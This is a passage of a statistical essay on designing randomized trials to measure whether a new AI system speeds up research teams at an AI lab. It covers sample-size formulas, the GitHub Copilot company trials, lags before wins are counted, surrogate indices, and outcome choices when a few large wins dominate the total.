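Some teams win more often than others because they have better people, easier problems or more computing power. Suppose each team has its own underlying rate of wins, meaning its long-run average under constant conditions. The *coefficient of variation* between teams, k, is the standard deviation of these rates divided by their mean. If the mean is one win a year and k is 0.5, roughly two-thirds of teams have rates between 0.5 and 1.5 wins a year. That much variation seems modest for research teams, though nobody has published a figure for an AI lab.

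Hayes and Bennett gave a formula for this situation in *Simple Sample Size Calculation for Cluster-Randomized Trials* (1999). If each team without the new system averages λ wins a year and the trial lasts T years, the number of teams needed in each group is:

c = 1 + 7.84 × [(1 + R)/(λT) + k²(1 + R²)] / (R − 1)²

The extra 1 corrects for having few teams. The first term in the square brackets comes from the randomness of when wins arrive, and the second comes from the differences between teams. Without the second term, the formula would be the Poisson calculation again. The second term includes R² because a system that multiplies every team's rate by R also multiplies the gaps between teams by R.

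For a speedup of 1.5 in the example lab, λ is 1 and k is 0.5. In a one-year trial, the first term is 2.5 and the second is 0.25 × 3.25, or 0.81, which add up to 3.31. Multiplying by 7.84, dividing by 0.25 and adding 1 gives 104.9, so the lab needs 105 teams in each group but has 15.

Now let the trial run longer. The first term shrinks toward zero as T grows, but the second doesn't contain T at all. In a trial of unlimited length, the requirement is:

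c = 1 + 7.84 × k²(1 + R²) / (R − 1)²

With the same numbers, this is 1 + 7.84 × 0.81/0.25, so the lab needs at least 27 teams in each group however long the trial runs. A longer trial measures each team's rate more precisely, but it can't correct for stronger teams being assigned to one group by chance. Counting smaller wins doesn't lower this minimum either, because raising λ has the same effect on the formula as raising T.

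| Coefficient of variation between teams (k) | Teams per group, one year | Teams per group, five years | Teams per group, unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 17 | No minimum |
| 0.25 | 86 | 24 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 43 | 27 |
| 1 | 182 | 119 | 103 |

In a one-year trial, differences between teams matter less than the scarcity of wins. Going from identical teams to a k of 0.5 raises the requirement from 80 teams to 105, but a lab with 15 has too few either way. Differences between teams matter more in a five-year trial, where the same change raises the requirement from 17 to 43.

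If the number of teams is fixed at 15 per group and k is 0.5, the smallest detectable speedup is about 2.9 after one year, 2.0 after five years and 1.76 with unlimited time. The Poisson calculation for identical teams gave 2.3 after one year and roughly 1.5 after five.

The lab could try to estimate k from its own records. Any variance in the teams' past counts beyond the Poisson amount reflects real differences between them. With a mean of one win a year and a k of 0.5, the variance would be 1.25 instead of 1. But an estimate of the variance from 30 teams in one year has a standard error of about 0.32, which is larger than the 0.25 difference the lab is trying to detect. One year of records can't distinguish identical teams from teams with a k of 0.5, so the lab should do the calculation for several values of k.

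The limit of 27 teams applies when the lab knows nothing about its teams beforehand. If it knows which ones were more productive before the trial, it can use that when it assigns teams or analyzes the results. The number of teams needed then depends only on the variation between teams that their history doesn't predict. Hemming and Taljaard say that such baseline measurements can substantially increase a trial's power.

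How much baseline data help depends on how well past wins predict teams' underlying rates. If those rates stay constant and k is 0.5, one year of past wins predicts only 20% of the variation in them, because a single year's count is mostly luck. The minimum for a trial of unlimited length then falls from 27 teams per group to 22. Four years of past wins predict half of the variation and lower the minimum to 14, which the example lab can just manage. But few teams keep the same people and problems for four years. Baseline data also do very little for a short trial. Even with the four-year history, a one-year trial needs 93 teams per group instead of 105, because past wins can't predict the random timing of new ones.

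### What three company trials could detect

The same power calculation has limited what trials of AI tools inside companies can detect, even with far more people. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analyzed three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran the trials between 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt the tool. The main outcome was the number of *pull requests* (proposed code changes) each developer completed per week. Multiplying the standard error of each trial's estimate by 2.8 gives the smallest effect that the trial could have detected with 80% power.

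| Trial | Developers | Unit of assignment | Estimated increase in pull requests | Standard error | Smallest detectable increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | Teams and individuals | 27.4% | 12.9 points | 36% |
| Accenture | 320 | Individuals | 17.9% | 18.7 points | 52% |
| Manufacturer | 3,054 | Teams | 54.0% | 42.6 points | 119% |
| All three | 4,867 after exclusions | | 26.1% | 10.3 points | 29% |

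Only the Microsoft estimate is statistically significant by itself. Even with nearly 5,000 developers, the combined trials could reliably detect only an increase of 29% or more. The 95% interval around the combined estimate runs from about 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues call each experiment noisy and describe statistical power as a challenge despite the large number of developers.

The manufacturer's result was the least precise, even though it had the most developers. It gave Copilot to all of its teams in random order over about six weeks, which left little time to compare teams that had it with teams that didn't. Cui and colleagues weighted each trial by its precision, so the manufacturer's 3,054 developers account for about 6% of the combined estimate and Accenture's 320 for about 30%.

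Cui and colleagues attribute this partly to the outcome they measured, completed pull requests. Only 37% of developer-weeks at Microsoft and 13% at Accenture had any. The standard deviation was larger than the mean at all three companies. In Microsoft's control group before the trial, for example, it was 1.49 and the mean was 0.86. One developer-week at Microsoft had 892 pull requests. Pull requests are routine work and ought to be much more regular than research wins.

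Low uptake reduced precision just as much. In the first two weeks at Microsoft, only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up, and the company sent reminders months later. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without, with a standard error of 3.8 points. To estimate the effect on people who used Copilot because they had access, Cui and colleagues divided both numbers by the difference in use between the groups, which averaged only about 18 percentage points over that period. This raised the estimate to 22% and the standard error to 22 points. Their main estimate gives more weight to weeks when the difference in use was larger, which reduced the standard error to 12.9 points.

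Shortly after uptake improved, Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after layoffs that removed 42% of the participants, and Microsoft stopped logging all of the usage data. For the 204 developers who remained, Cui and colleagues estimated a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including this trial would lower the combined estimate from 26% to 21%.

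If a lab ignores the random assignment and compares teams that adopted the system with teams that didn't, its standard errors won't cover the possibility that the adopters differed from the rest in ways that changed over time, even if the estimate looks more precise. Cui and colleagues report estimates of Copilot's effect on pull requests that don't rely only on random assignment, and these look far more precise than the randomized ones. Across the three companies, the estimated increase was 6.2%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. But at Accenture the same method gave 53%, against 18% from the randomized comparison, and at the manufacturer it gave 2%, against 54%.

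The Microsoft trial assigned 1,130 developers in teams averaging about six people, and another 616 individually. It therefore had roughly 800 separately assigned units, about 180 of them teams, compared with 30 in the example lab. The example lab has some advantages, since it can require teams to use the new system and can run the trial for a full year. It could also combine several trials, as Cui and colleagues did. However, Chan and colleagues caution that such trials are difficult to compare over time, because people's skills differ and human performance is less reproducible than AI performance. Pooling trials of successive AI systems would also average the speedups of different systems.

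A lab can also get more units by randomizing tasks instead of people, so that each developer does some tasks with AI and some without. METR (2026) did this in the trial that developers were increasingly reluctant to join. Returning participants took an estimated 18% less time with AI, a speedup of about 1.2, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true speedup could be much higher among the developers and tasks missing from the trial. Adding more participants like those already in it would not correct for their absence.

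## Deciding how long to run the trial

The calculations so far leave out the lag between doing the work and counting the win. With a longer lag, more of the wins counted during the trial come from work done before either group had the new system, so the trial has to run longer.

### Where the lag comes from

A new training method usually starts as an experiment on a small model. If it works, the team tries it on larger models. If it still works, the lab trains a model it intends to use with the method. An idea can fail at any stage, and it often has to wait for computing power. As Tadepalli points out, researchers without computing power can't find out which of their ideas work.

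Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains change with scale and some overlap with gains from other changes, so a lab can't settle an idea's value with small experiments. It has to test a change at close to full size, alongside the other changes it plans to adopt.

The final training run can take most of a year. Epoch AI estimates that training runs for leading language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 each year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. On that trend, runs would reach nine months around 2027. Epoch AI also says that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. A lab can avoid both delays by counting a win when it commits the change to a training run.

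Some wins take much less time. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) cataloged 36 innovations, 9 of which took negligible computation to test. Changes that make a model run faster without altering its output need enough hardware for a realistic test, but not a long training run.

Nobody appears to have published how long an AI lab takes to get from the first experiment on an idea to its adoption. The examples below assume that this lag averages nine months and follows an *exponential distribution*, in which short lags are common and a few are very long. Half of wins then reach adoption within about six months, and a quarter take more than a year.

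A lab can estimate how long its own winning ideas take to be adopted, on average, by adding the date of the first experiment to its record of each past win. It should use only ideas that are at least two or three years old, because the recent ideas it has already adopted are mostly those that took the least time. Even then, 30 wins would only narrow the average to between about six and twelve months.

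### How earlier work dilutes the result

Let L be the average lag and T the length of the trial. A win that the lab counts t months into the trial comes from work done after assignment only if its lag was shorter than t. With an exponential lag, the probability of that is 1 − e^(−t/L), which starts at zero and rises toward one. Averaging it over the whole trial gives the fraction of wins that come from work done after assignment:

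f = 1 − (L/T)(1 − e^(−T/L))

This assumes that teams work at a steady rate. With a nine-month lag and a twelve-month trial, f is 1 − 0.75 × 0.736, or about 45%. The new system can't have affected the other 55%. If the true speedup is R, the apparent speedup is 1 + f(R − 1), so a true speedup of 2 looks like 1.45.

The table applies the earlier Poisson calculation to the apparent speedup. Without a lag, detecting a speedup of 2 would take 24 control wins.

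| Length of trial | Wins from work done after assignment | Apparent speedup when the true one is 2 | Control wins needed | Control wins in the example lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 27% | 1.27 | 244 | 7.5 |
| 12 months | 45% | 1.45 | 96 | 15 |
| 24 months | 65% | 1.65 | 49 | 30 |
| 36 months | 75% | 1.75 | 38 | 45 |

The example lab would need about 32 months to detect a doubling of research speed, compared with 19 months if wins arrived immediately. In a one-year trial, the delay before wins arrive reduces the power to detect a doubling from about 60% to 20% and raises the smallest detectable speedup from 2.3x to 3.9x.

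A doubling is a lot to expect from one new system. METR's estimate for Anthropic was also about 2, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3. But METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with an earlier period, and Anthropic's researchers used a series of AI systems over that time.

The distribution of the lag matters as well as its average. If every win took exactly nine months, only a quarter of the wins in a one-year trial would come from work done after assignment, and all the wins in a six-month trial would come from earlier work.

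A lab that can estimate its average lag can correct the measured speedup by dividing the apparent gain by f. The first section's result of 22 wins against 15 gave an apparent speedup of 1.47, a gain of 0.47. With f at 0.45, the corrected speedup is about 2.0. The same division widens the confidence interval from 0.76–2.8 to about 0.5–5. The correction removes the bias but adds no information, and it introduces new error because the lag is only an estimate.

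### Counting the right wins

Running the trial for longer is the simplest remedy, but the lab would have to withhold a better system from half its teams for nearly three years. The lab could instead keep the trial to one year and change which wins it counts. The next table shows the effect for the example lab when the true speedup is 2.

| Wins that the lab counts | Apparent speedup | Expected control wins | Power |
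|---|---|---|---|
| All wins adopted during the year | 1.45 | 15 | 20% |
| Wins adopted in the last six months | 1.63 | 7.5 | 18% |
| Wins from work begun during the year and adopted by its end | 2 | 6.7 | 32% |
| Wins from work begun during the year and adopted within two years of its start | 2 | 12.8 | 54% |

Discarding the first six months makes the apparent speedup more accurate, since most of the early wins come from old work. But it removes half the data, so power falls slightly. Discarding just the first two or three months would raise power by only about one percentage point.

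Dating each win by when the work began is more useful, because it removes exactly the wins the new system couldn't have affected. The power rises from 20% to 32%, even though fewer than half of the control group's wins remain. But deciding when work began is difficult. A researcher may have had an idea in March, tried it briefly in May and returned to it in September with the new system's help. If the trial started in July, someone has to decide whether that win counts, and a person who hopes the system works will be tempted to count it.

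The lab should therefore choose a rule before the trial for deciding which projects count, such as one based on the date of the first logged experiment, and have someone apply it without knowing which group the team was in. Any rule will miss some real benefits. For example, if the system is especially good at rescuing old projects, a rule that excludes them will understate the speedup.

Dating wins doesn't solve the problem of work still unfinished at the cutoff. If the lag is the same in both groups, each loses the same proportion of its wins and the ratio stays correct. But a new AI system may well change the lag. If it adds no wins and only shortens the average lag from nine months to six, the teams using it will have finished 57% of the wins they began by the end of the year, and the control teams 45%. The lab would measure a speedup of 1.27, although both groups will produce the same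 number of wins in the long run. Getting a result three months sooner has some value, but it doesn't raise the rate of progress.

The error can also go the other way. If the new system helps teams come up with twice as many ideas but they have no more computing power to test them, the ideas will queue, the lag will grow, and more of the extra wins will arrive after the cutoff.

Following the teams for another year reduces both problems. In the example where the system only shortens the lag, the false speedup falls from 1.27 to 1.10. When the system doubles research speed, the follow-up raises power from 32% to 54%, close to what the trial would have had without the lag. The lab can give everyone the new system during the follow-up, since it is only waiting for earlier work to finish. The control teams might then finish their old projects faster or drop them for new ones, so the lab should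 record which projects they abandon and why.

The main drawback of a follow-up is that the answer takes two years. The choice of cutoff also matters, because wins tend to arrive in batches. If a lab adopts most changes at the start of a large training run, a cutoff one week before the run would exclude many wins that a cutoff one week later would include. The lab should set the cutoff shortly after a planned run, and keep to that plan if the run is delayed.

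### When the AI system changes during the trial

In a two-year trial, the lab may replace the AI system being tested within months, long before it has a result. METR published lessons from a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory biology tasks with or without AI. Developers launched four new frontier models during the eight weeks of tasks. Systems inside a lab may change even more often than public ones, since labs also use models they haven't released.

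A longer trial reduces the share of wins that come from work done before it began, but increases the share from work done with systems the lab no longer uses. Suppose that the example lab introduces a new system every six months and gives each one to the 15 teams in the treatment group. If the teams work at a constant rate, 55% of the wins in a one-year trial come from work done before the trial, 31% from work done with the first system and 14% from work done with the second. In a three-year trial, only 25% come from earlier work, but the rest are spread over six systems, and the newest accounts for less than 5% of all wins.

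The lab could freeze the system instead. Paskov and colleagues report that practitioners wanted developers to guarantee that a model would stay the same throughout a study. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, though its name hadn't changed. An AI lab can keep its own model fixed without anyone's permission. But after six months the frozen system would be out of date, and teams would be asking for a newer one.

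Studies of large language models in medicine can be stale by the time they are published. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time between the release of the newest model named in a study and the study's publication. The average rose from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in the second quarter of 2026.

If the lab lets the system change during the trial, it has to say what it is measuring. Paskov and colleagues point out that a comparison can remain valid when an update reaches all participants in the same way, but that it then measures the effect of access to a changing system. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, describes the same problem in long product experiments. It suggests defining the effect as a comparison between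 two sequences of treatments, and it lists how to separate the contributions of individual updates as an open question.

For a lab, one sequence could be "always the newest system" and the other "always the system before that". This comparison stays well defined however often the systems change, and no control team falls more than one release behind. But it also makes the effect smaller and so harder to detect. If each release makes research 1.2 times as fast as the last, detecting that speedup takes 431 control wins even without a lag. Keeping the control teams on one old system would increase the speedup to 1.44 after two releases, but it would also slow the lab's own research more.

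A lab can avoid mixing systems by running a six-month trial of a single system and then waiting a year. If the lab dates its wins, the control group can expect about six, and the power to detect a doubling is about 30%. The lab could then repeat the trial with each new system. METR's post proposes something similar for biology, with trials perhaps twice a year or one continuous trial that recruits new participants as models come out. But a lab can't recruit new teams in the same way, and its teams' work with one system would still be producing wins during the trial of the next.

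### Predicting late wins from early measures

The lab could also try to predict the late wins instead of waiting for them. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine several early measures to forecast a later outcome.

The lab would first use its past records to estimate a formula that predicts a team's eventual number of wins from early measures. The *surrogate index* is the number of wins this formula predicts for a team. Suppose each idea that passes small experiments predicts 0.1 extra wins, and each idea that survives a larger test predicts another 0.3. The lab would then calculate the index for every team in the trial and compare the two groups. If teams with the new system average two more ideas that pass small experiments and one more that survives a larger test than control teams do, the index predicts 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 1, or 0.5 extra wins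 per team. Since a control team averages one win, that is a speedup of 1.5.

Athey and colleagues tried the method on a job training program in California. They took the results for 5,445 people in Riverside and hid everything after the first six quarters. They used records of 13,725 people in three other places to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare receipt predicted employment over nine years. The resulting index predicted that the program had raised employment by 6.1 percentage points, and the true figure was 6.4. Assuming that the average effect over the first six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points. The index was much less accurate with only one quarter of data, when it predicted 1.1 points.

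The method depends on three assumptions. First, the treatment must be as good as random, which the lab guarantees by assigning teams at random. Second, the early measures must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the final outcome, so that once the lab knows a team's early results, knowing its group would not improve the forecast. Third, the early measures must predict the final outcome in the trial just as they did in the past records. Athey and colleagues call the second assumption *surrogacy* and the third *comparability*.

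A new way of doing research could easily break both of the last two. Athey and colleagues give the example of online advertising. If a company's past ads were informative, many of the people who clicked went on to buy, so clicks predicted sales. A clickbait ad gets more clicks without making anyone more interested in the product, so a formula based on the past ads will predict too many sales.

An AI system that is good at producing ideas that pass small experiments could have the same effect. Suppose a control team has five such ideas a year, one of which becomes a win. A team with the new system has ten, so the index predicts two wins and a speedup of 2. If each of the five extra ideas has only a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a win, the team can expect 1.25 wins, and the true speedup is 1.25. The index would understate the speedup if the system mainly helped teams choose ideas that scale well,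 because the number passing small experiments might not change.

Past records can mislead even if the new system doesn't change how research works. Strong teams pass more early tests and also get more wins for other reasons, so a formula based on past records overstates how much passing the tests contributes to wins. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) notes that ignoring this kind of confounding makes the predicted effects too large. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) describes a similar bias from later investments. If a lab gives extra computing power to projects that start well, the formula will attribute the resulting wins to the early success and predict too many wins for a new project that doesn't get the same support.

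These errors have no general limit. Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy or comparability fails and the outcome has no upper or lower bound, the data can't rule out any value for the true effect. They can derive limits for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a team has at least one win within two years. But that outcome would ignore the size of a win, which is much of what the lab wants to know.

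Online platforms have had more success, partly because they run so many similar experiments. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) compared the index with the actual two-month result in 200 tests at Netflix and found that the two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Most of the tests had no significant effect on either measure, which makes agreement easier. The index detected only 65% of the changes that had a significant benefit after two months. Sigerson and colleagues report that their participants generally thought an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those used to build it, and that it goes out of date. A lab testing a new generation of AI has no earlier trials of the same kind from which to build an index.

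A lab could still calculate an index after six months as a provisional estimate, if it fixes the formula before the trial and later compares the forecast with the wins that follow. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that checking such forecasts requires a long experiment. In the example lab, even a long experiment would be a weak check. If the true speedup is 2 and the lab follows its teams for the second year, the 95% interval will typically run from about 1.0 to 3.9, which is consistent with almost any forecast between no effect and a near quadrupling.

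## Choosing an outcome when a few wins dominate the total

If win sizes have a heavy tail, comparing the two groups by their average total win size per team is very noisy with 30 teams, and adding teams reduces the noise slowly. Other outcomes are less noisy than this obvious measure of research progress, mostly because they give less weight to the largest wins. The lab therefore has to decide how much of its progress it is willing to leave out of the measurement.

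### Why averages settle down slowly

The error in an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times the data. This rule requires a finite variance, so it fails when the tail index α is between 1 and 2. Much of the error in the total then comes from the largest win, which grows roughly in proportion to n^(1/α). Dividing by n gives the typical error in the average:

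error ∝ n^(1/α) / n = n^(−(1 − 1/α))

Halving the error therefore takes 2^(α/(α − 1)) times as much data.

| Tail index | Data needed to halve the error | Reduction in error from doubling the number of teams |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 1.5 | 8 times | 21% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 15% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | 6% |

Team totals have the same tail index as the wins that make them up. The example lab would need 120 teams per group to halve its error if the index is 1.5, and about 300 if it is 1.3.

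Replacing the ordinary average with a more sophisticated one doesn't solve the problem. *Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) shows how short a valid confidence interval for an average can be. When the variance is infinite, the best possible interval shrinks at essentially the same slow rate as one based on the ordinary average.

eBay has this problem with customer spending, as Wang and Burke (2019) describe in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*. They estimated that spending has a tail index between 1 and 2. They drew two random groups of two million customers each, treated both identically, and repeated this a thousand times. The measured difference in average spending had a standard deviation of 3.75%. A real experiment of that size would have 80% power only if the change raised spending by about 10.5% or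 more, which is far more than most changes to a website achieve.

### Why the standard error misleads

A lab can always calculate a standard error from its results, even when the true variance is infinite. Suppose most teams make progress worth about 1 unit a year, but one team in 100 has a giant win worth 200. The true average is about 3, and two-thirds of it comes from giant wins. If the lab studies 15 teams, there is an 86% chance that none of them has a giant win. The lab then sees an average of about 1 with a small standard error, and its confidence interval excludes the true average.

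If a giant win does occur, the standard error grows with it. If the win has size X and all the other results are negligible, the group's average and its standard error are both X/15. The difference between the groups is then about one standard error, while significance requires about two. A single giant win therefore can't make the result significant, however much it increases the apparent speedup.

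False positives are also possible. Chiang, Sasaki and Wang (2023), in *Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data*, studied estimates that still depend noticeably on the largest cluster even when there are many clusters. In their illustration, the usual cutoff of 1.96 standard errors, which should give false positives 5% of the time, gives them 8.7% of the time at an index of 1.5 and 25% at 1.25. Comparing two groups of equal size is less prone to this error because both groups are skewed in the same direction under the null hypothesis.

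Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved that a test of an average can't reliably detect a difference without assumptions about the distribution of results. If a lab tests whether an average equals some value, and requires a false positive rate of at most 5% whatever the distribution, then the test has no more power than announcing an effect at random 5% of the time, however far the true average is from that value.

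The proof starts with any distribution whose average differs from the value being tested. It adds an outcome so rare that the trial will almost certainly not include it, but extreme enough to move the average to that value. The null hypothesis is now true, but the lab will almost certainly see the same data as before. The test must therefore reject the null hypothesis about equally often in both cases, which means at most 5% of the time.

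The result also applies when the variance is finite but the lab doesn't know how large it could be. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) explains that a useful test needs a limit known in advance, such as an upper bound on the variance. The share of training compute saved has such a limit, but any safe limit on chip-hours saved would be so high that the interval would be too wide to use.

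Because team totals can't be negative, the lab can put a useful lower limit on their average. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops valid tests for such averages, even when the variance is infinite. But Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, shows that such data give no useful upper limit. The lab would need an upper limit for the control group to prove that the new system raises average progress, since those teams might have missed their giant wins that year. The lab can still test whether the system had any effect at all, because that test relies only on the random assignment.

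### Advertising experiments with a million people

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analyzed 25 randomized advertising experiments by large American retailers and financial firms, which together spent $2.8 million on the ads. The median campaign reached more than a million people. Even so, the median 95% confidence interval for the return on ad spending was over 100 percentage points wide, enough to run from a 50% loss to a 50% profit.

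The cause was the variation in how much people spend. An earlier version of the paper, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), describes a typical retail campaign that cost 14 cents per person. The average person spent $7 at the store during the campaign, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the ads had to raise average spending by 35 cents. An experiment with 200,000 people would miss an effect of that size 74% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 1.4 million people.

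These calculations only concern whether the ads had any effect. The median campaign would have had to be 9 times larger to distinguish a 50% return from breaking even, and the median retail campaign would have had to be 61 times larger to do the same for a 10% return.

An AI lab is looking for a much bigger effect than the advertisers, who needed to detect a 5% increase in an outcome whose standard deviation was about ten times its mean. With the lognormal win sizes described earlier, the standard deviation of a team's yearly total is only 1.75 times the mean. Detecting a 1.5x speedup would therefore take about 190 teams per group instead of 700,000 people. That is still far more teams than the example lab has.

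### Other outcomes, applied to one invented trial

Suppose a smaller trial with 12 teams produced these results.

| Team | AI system | Size of each win (millions of chip-hours saved) | Total | Experiments run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | New | None | 0 | 50 |
| B | New | 2 | 2 | 70 |
| C | New | 2, 1 | 3 | 80 |
| D | New | 4 | 4 | 75 |
| E | New | 3, 3 | 6 | 85 |
| F | New | 9 | 9 | 60 |
| G | Previous | None | 0 | 30 |
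| H | Previous | None | 0 | 25 |
| I | Previous | 1 | 1 | 40 |
| J | Previous | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| K | Previous | 2, 1 | 3 | 35 |
| L | Previous | 60 | 60 | 50 |

Most teams with the new system did better than most teams without it, but team L had a very large win. The next table compares the groups on six outcomes. The last column shows what the lab would have found if it had happened to assign teams F and L to each other's groups and their results had been the same.

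| Outcome | New system compared with previous | With F and L swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Average total | 0.36 times | 5.0 times |
| Average total, each win capped at 10 | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Average of log(1 + total), converted back to a ratio | 1.2 times | 2.2 times |
| Ranks: how often a new-system team beats a control team | 67% of pairs | 69% of pairs |
| Number of wins | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
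| Experiments run | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |

Swapping two teams changes the average from a large slowdown to a fivefold speedup. The other outcomes change much less, but they give different effect sizes because they measure different things.

Capping, which statisticians call *winsorizing*, replaces every value above a limit with the limit itself, so the variance is finite. Suppose win sizes follow a power law with an index of 1.5, and the lab caps each win at ten times the smallest size it counts. The cap affects only about 3% of wins but removes 21% of the total gain. With this cap, the smallest speedup the example lab can detect in a one-year trial is about 2.4.

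The result depends on where the lab puts the cap. In the invented trial, a cap of 10 gives a ratio of 1.5 and a cap of 20 gives 0.92, so a lab that chose the cap after seeing the data could report either a speedup or a slowdown. Companies often cap at the 99th percentile, but 15 teams are too few to define one. A lab should set the cap beforehand from its past wins and use the same cap for both groups. Wang and Burke ran 500 comparisons between identically treated groups, of which 50 were expected to come out significant. With a separate cap for each group, 79 did, compared with 46 when the groups shared a cap.

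Capping also means that the lab estimates the effect on capped results rather than actual ones, as *Towards Optimal Estimators for Randomized Control Trials* (2026) points out. If the new system made every win 1.5 times as large without adding any, the capped measure would show an increase of only about 1.4 times. If the system only enlarged wins that were already above the cap, the measure would show no effect. Trimming, which discards extreme values, loses more information. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) combines trimming with data from before the experiment to make comparisons more sensitive, but a lab can hardly justify deleting its best result.

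Taking logarithms keeps every win in the comparison, but going from 1 to 10 then counts as much as going from 10 to 100. Zero also has no logarithm, and about 37% of the control teams in the example lab will have no wins in a year. The same problem arose in 48 of 133 articles that used logs or related methods, according to *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022).

Dropping the teams without wins leaves out one of the system's main possible benefits, helping a team get a win at all. In the invented trial, it would also turn the result into a 4% slowdown. Many researchers instead add 1 before taking logs, but then the answer depends on the units. The table's ratio is 1.2 with savings measured in millions of chip-hours, but it would be 3.9 with the same savings measured in thousands.

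In *Logs with zeros?*, Chen and Roth (2022) proved that if a treatment changes how many results are zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size from log(1 + Y) by changing the units of Y. They reanalyzed papers from a leading economics journal that used a similar transformation, and in half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimate by more than 100%. The example lab would have the same problem, because a speedup of 1.5 would reduce the share of teams without wins from 37% to 22%. By Chen and Roth's approximation, switching from millions to thousands of chip-hours would then multiply the apparent speedup by about 2.7.

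They also proved that no other formula can fix this completely. When some results are zero, no measure can meet three conditions at once: being an average of the effects on individual teams, staying the same when the units change, and being calculable from a trial's data. The ratio of the two groups' averages meets the last two, but a few large wins can dominate it again.

Ranks avoid both problems. The lab sorts all the teams by their totals and calculates how often a team with the new system beats a control team, counting ties as half. Team L ranks first whether its win saved 60 million chip-hours or 10 million. The related *Hodges-Lehmann estimate* is the median of the differences between every new-system team and every control team. In the invented trial, it is 2 million chip-hours in favor of the new system.

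The Hodges-Lehmann estimate can be far more precise than the difference in averages. Athey, Bickel and colleagues (2021), in *Semiparametric Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, simulated trials with 20,000 observations from a distribution with a tail index of 1. Across simulations, the standard deviation was 127 for the difference in averages and 0.026 for the Hodges-Lehmann estimate. With data from a bell curve, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate was nearly as precise as the difference in averages. But these simulations assume that the treatment adds the same amount to every result. If it helps some teams far more than others, the Hodges-Lehmann estimate can differ greatly from the average effect. A lab also can't convert "67% of pairs" into a speedup without assuming how the system affects wins of different sizes.

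Counting wins above a threshold gives a speedup directly. The count's variance is finite however large the wins are, and the lab can use the sample sizes already calculated for counts. But the count ignores how far each win exceeds the threshold. In the invented trial, L's win and I's win count equally, although one is 60 times as large as the other.

Raising the threshold makes the count more relevant but leaves fewer wins. With a tail index of 1.5, only 3% of wins are at least ten times the minimum size. The example lab's control group would have one of these about every two years, and collecting the 78 needed to detect a speedup of 1.5 would take 164 years. With a low threshold, a team can more easily raise its count with trivial improvements or by reporting one improvement as two. A count can also overstate a speedup. If the system makes every idea 1.5 times as valuable, some ideas that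 were too small to count will now pass the threshold. If the power law continues below the threshold, the count rises by a factor of 1.5^1.5, or about 1.8.

Proxy outcomes, such as experiments run or code merged, are the most precise. In the invented trial, only the difference in experiments is statistically significant. But proxies don't measure wins. Team F ran fewer experiments than every other new-system team except A, but got the largest win in the group.

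### If the rare wins are most of the progress

All these alternatives play down the largest wins, which the lab cares about most. With a tail index of 1.5, the top fifth of wins account for 58% of the total gain. A measure that treats them like any other win could miss a system that produces breakthroughs, or give a high score to one that produces trivial wins. Whether this matters depends on which wins the system adds.

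| Effect of the new system | Ratio of win counts | Ratio of total gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many wins of every size | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many wins in the bottom four-fifths, no change at the top | 1.8 | 1.42 |
| Twice as many wins in the top fifth, no change below | 1.2 | 1.58 |

If the system raises the rate of all wins by the same factor, the expected count and the expected total both rise by that factor. Even a lab that cares only about the total should then use the count, because it is far less noisy and the sizes of the wins add no information about the speedup.

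If the system adds only small wins, counting wins overstates the speedup. The count gives a speedup of 1.8, but the total gain is only 1.42 times as large, or 1.31 times if the tail index is 1.3. Capping each win at the 80th percentile of win size would reduce the error, giving about 1.7.

The objection is about the third case. The count shows a speedup of only 1.2, which the example lab would need 29 years to detect. The average total wouldn't detect the effect either, because its variance is infinite. Counting only the largest wins would be better, but it would still take eight years, because the control group would have three a year and would need about 24 for the lab to detect a doubling. Whichever outcome the lab chooses, a trial of this size can't reliably detect a system that increases only the number of breakthroughs.

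The lab also can't use the trial to find out which case it is in. Suppose the teams with the new system had six large wins and the control teams had three. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of these counts runs from about 0.5 to 8, which is compatible with all three rows, so the lab has to rely partly on evidence from elsewhere.

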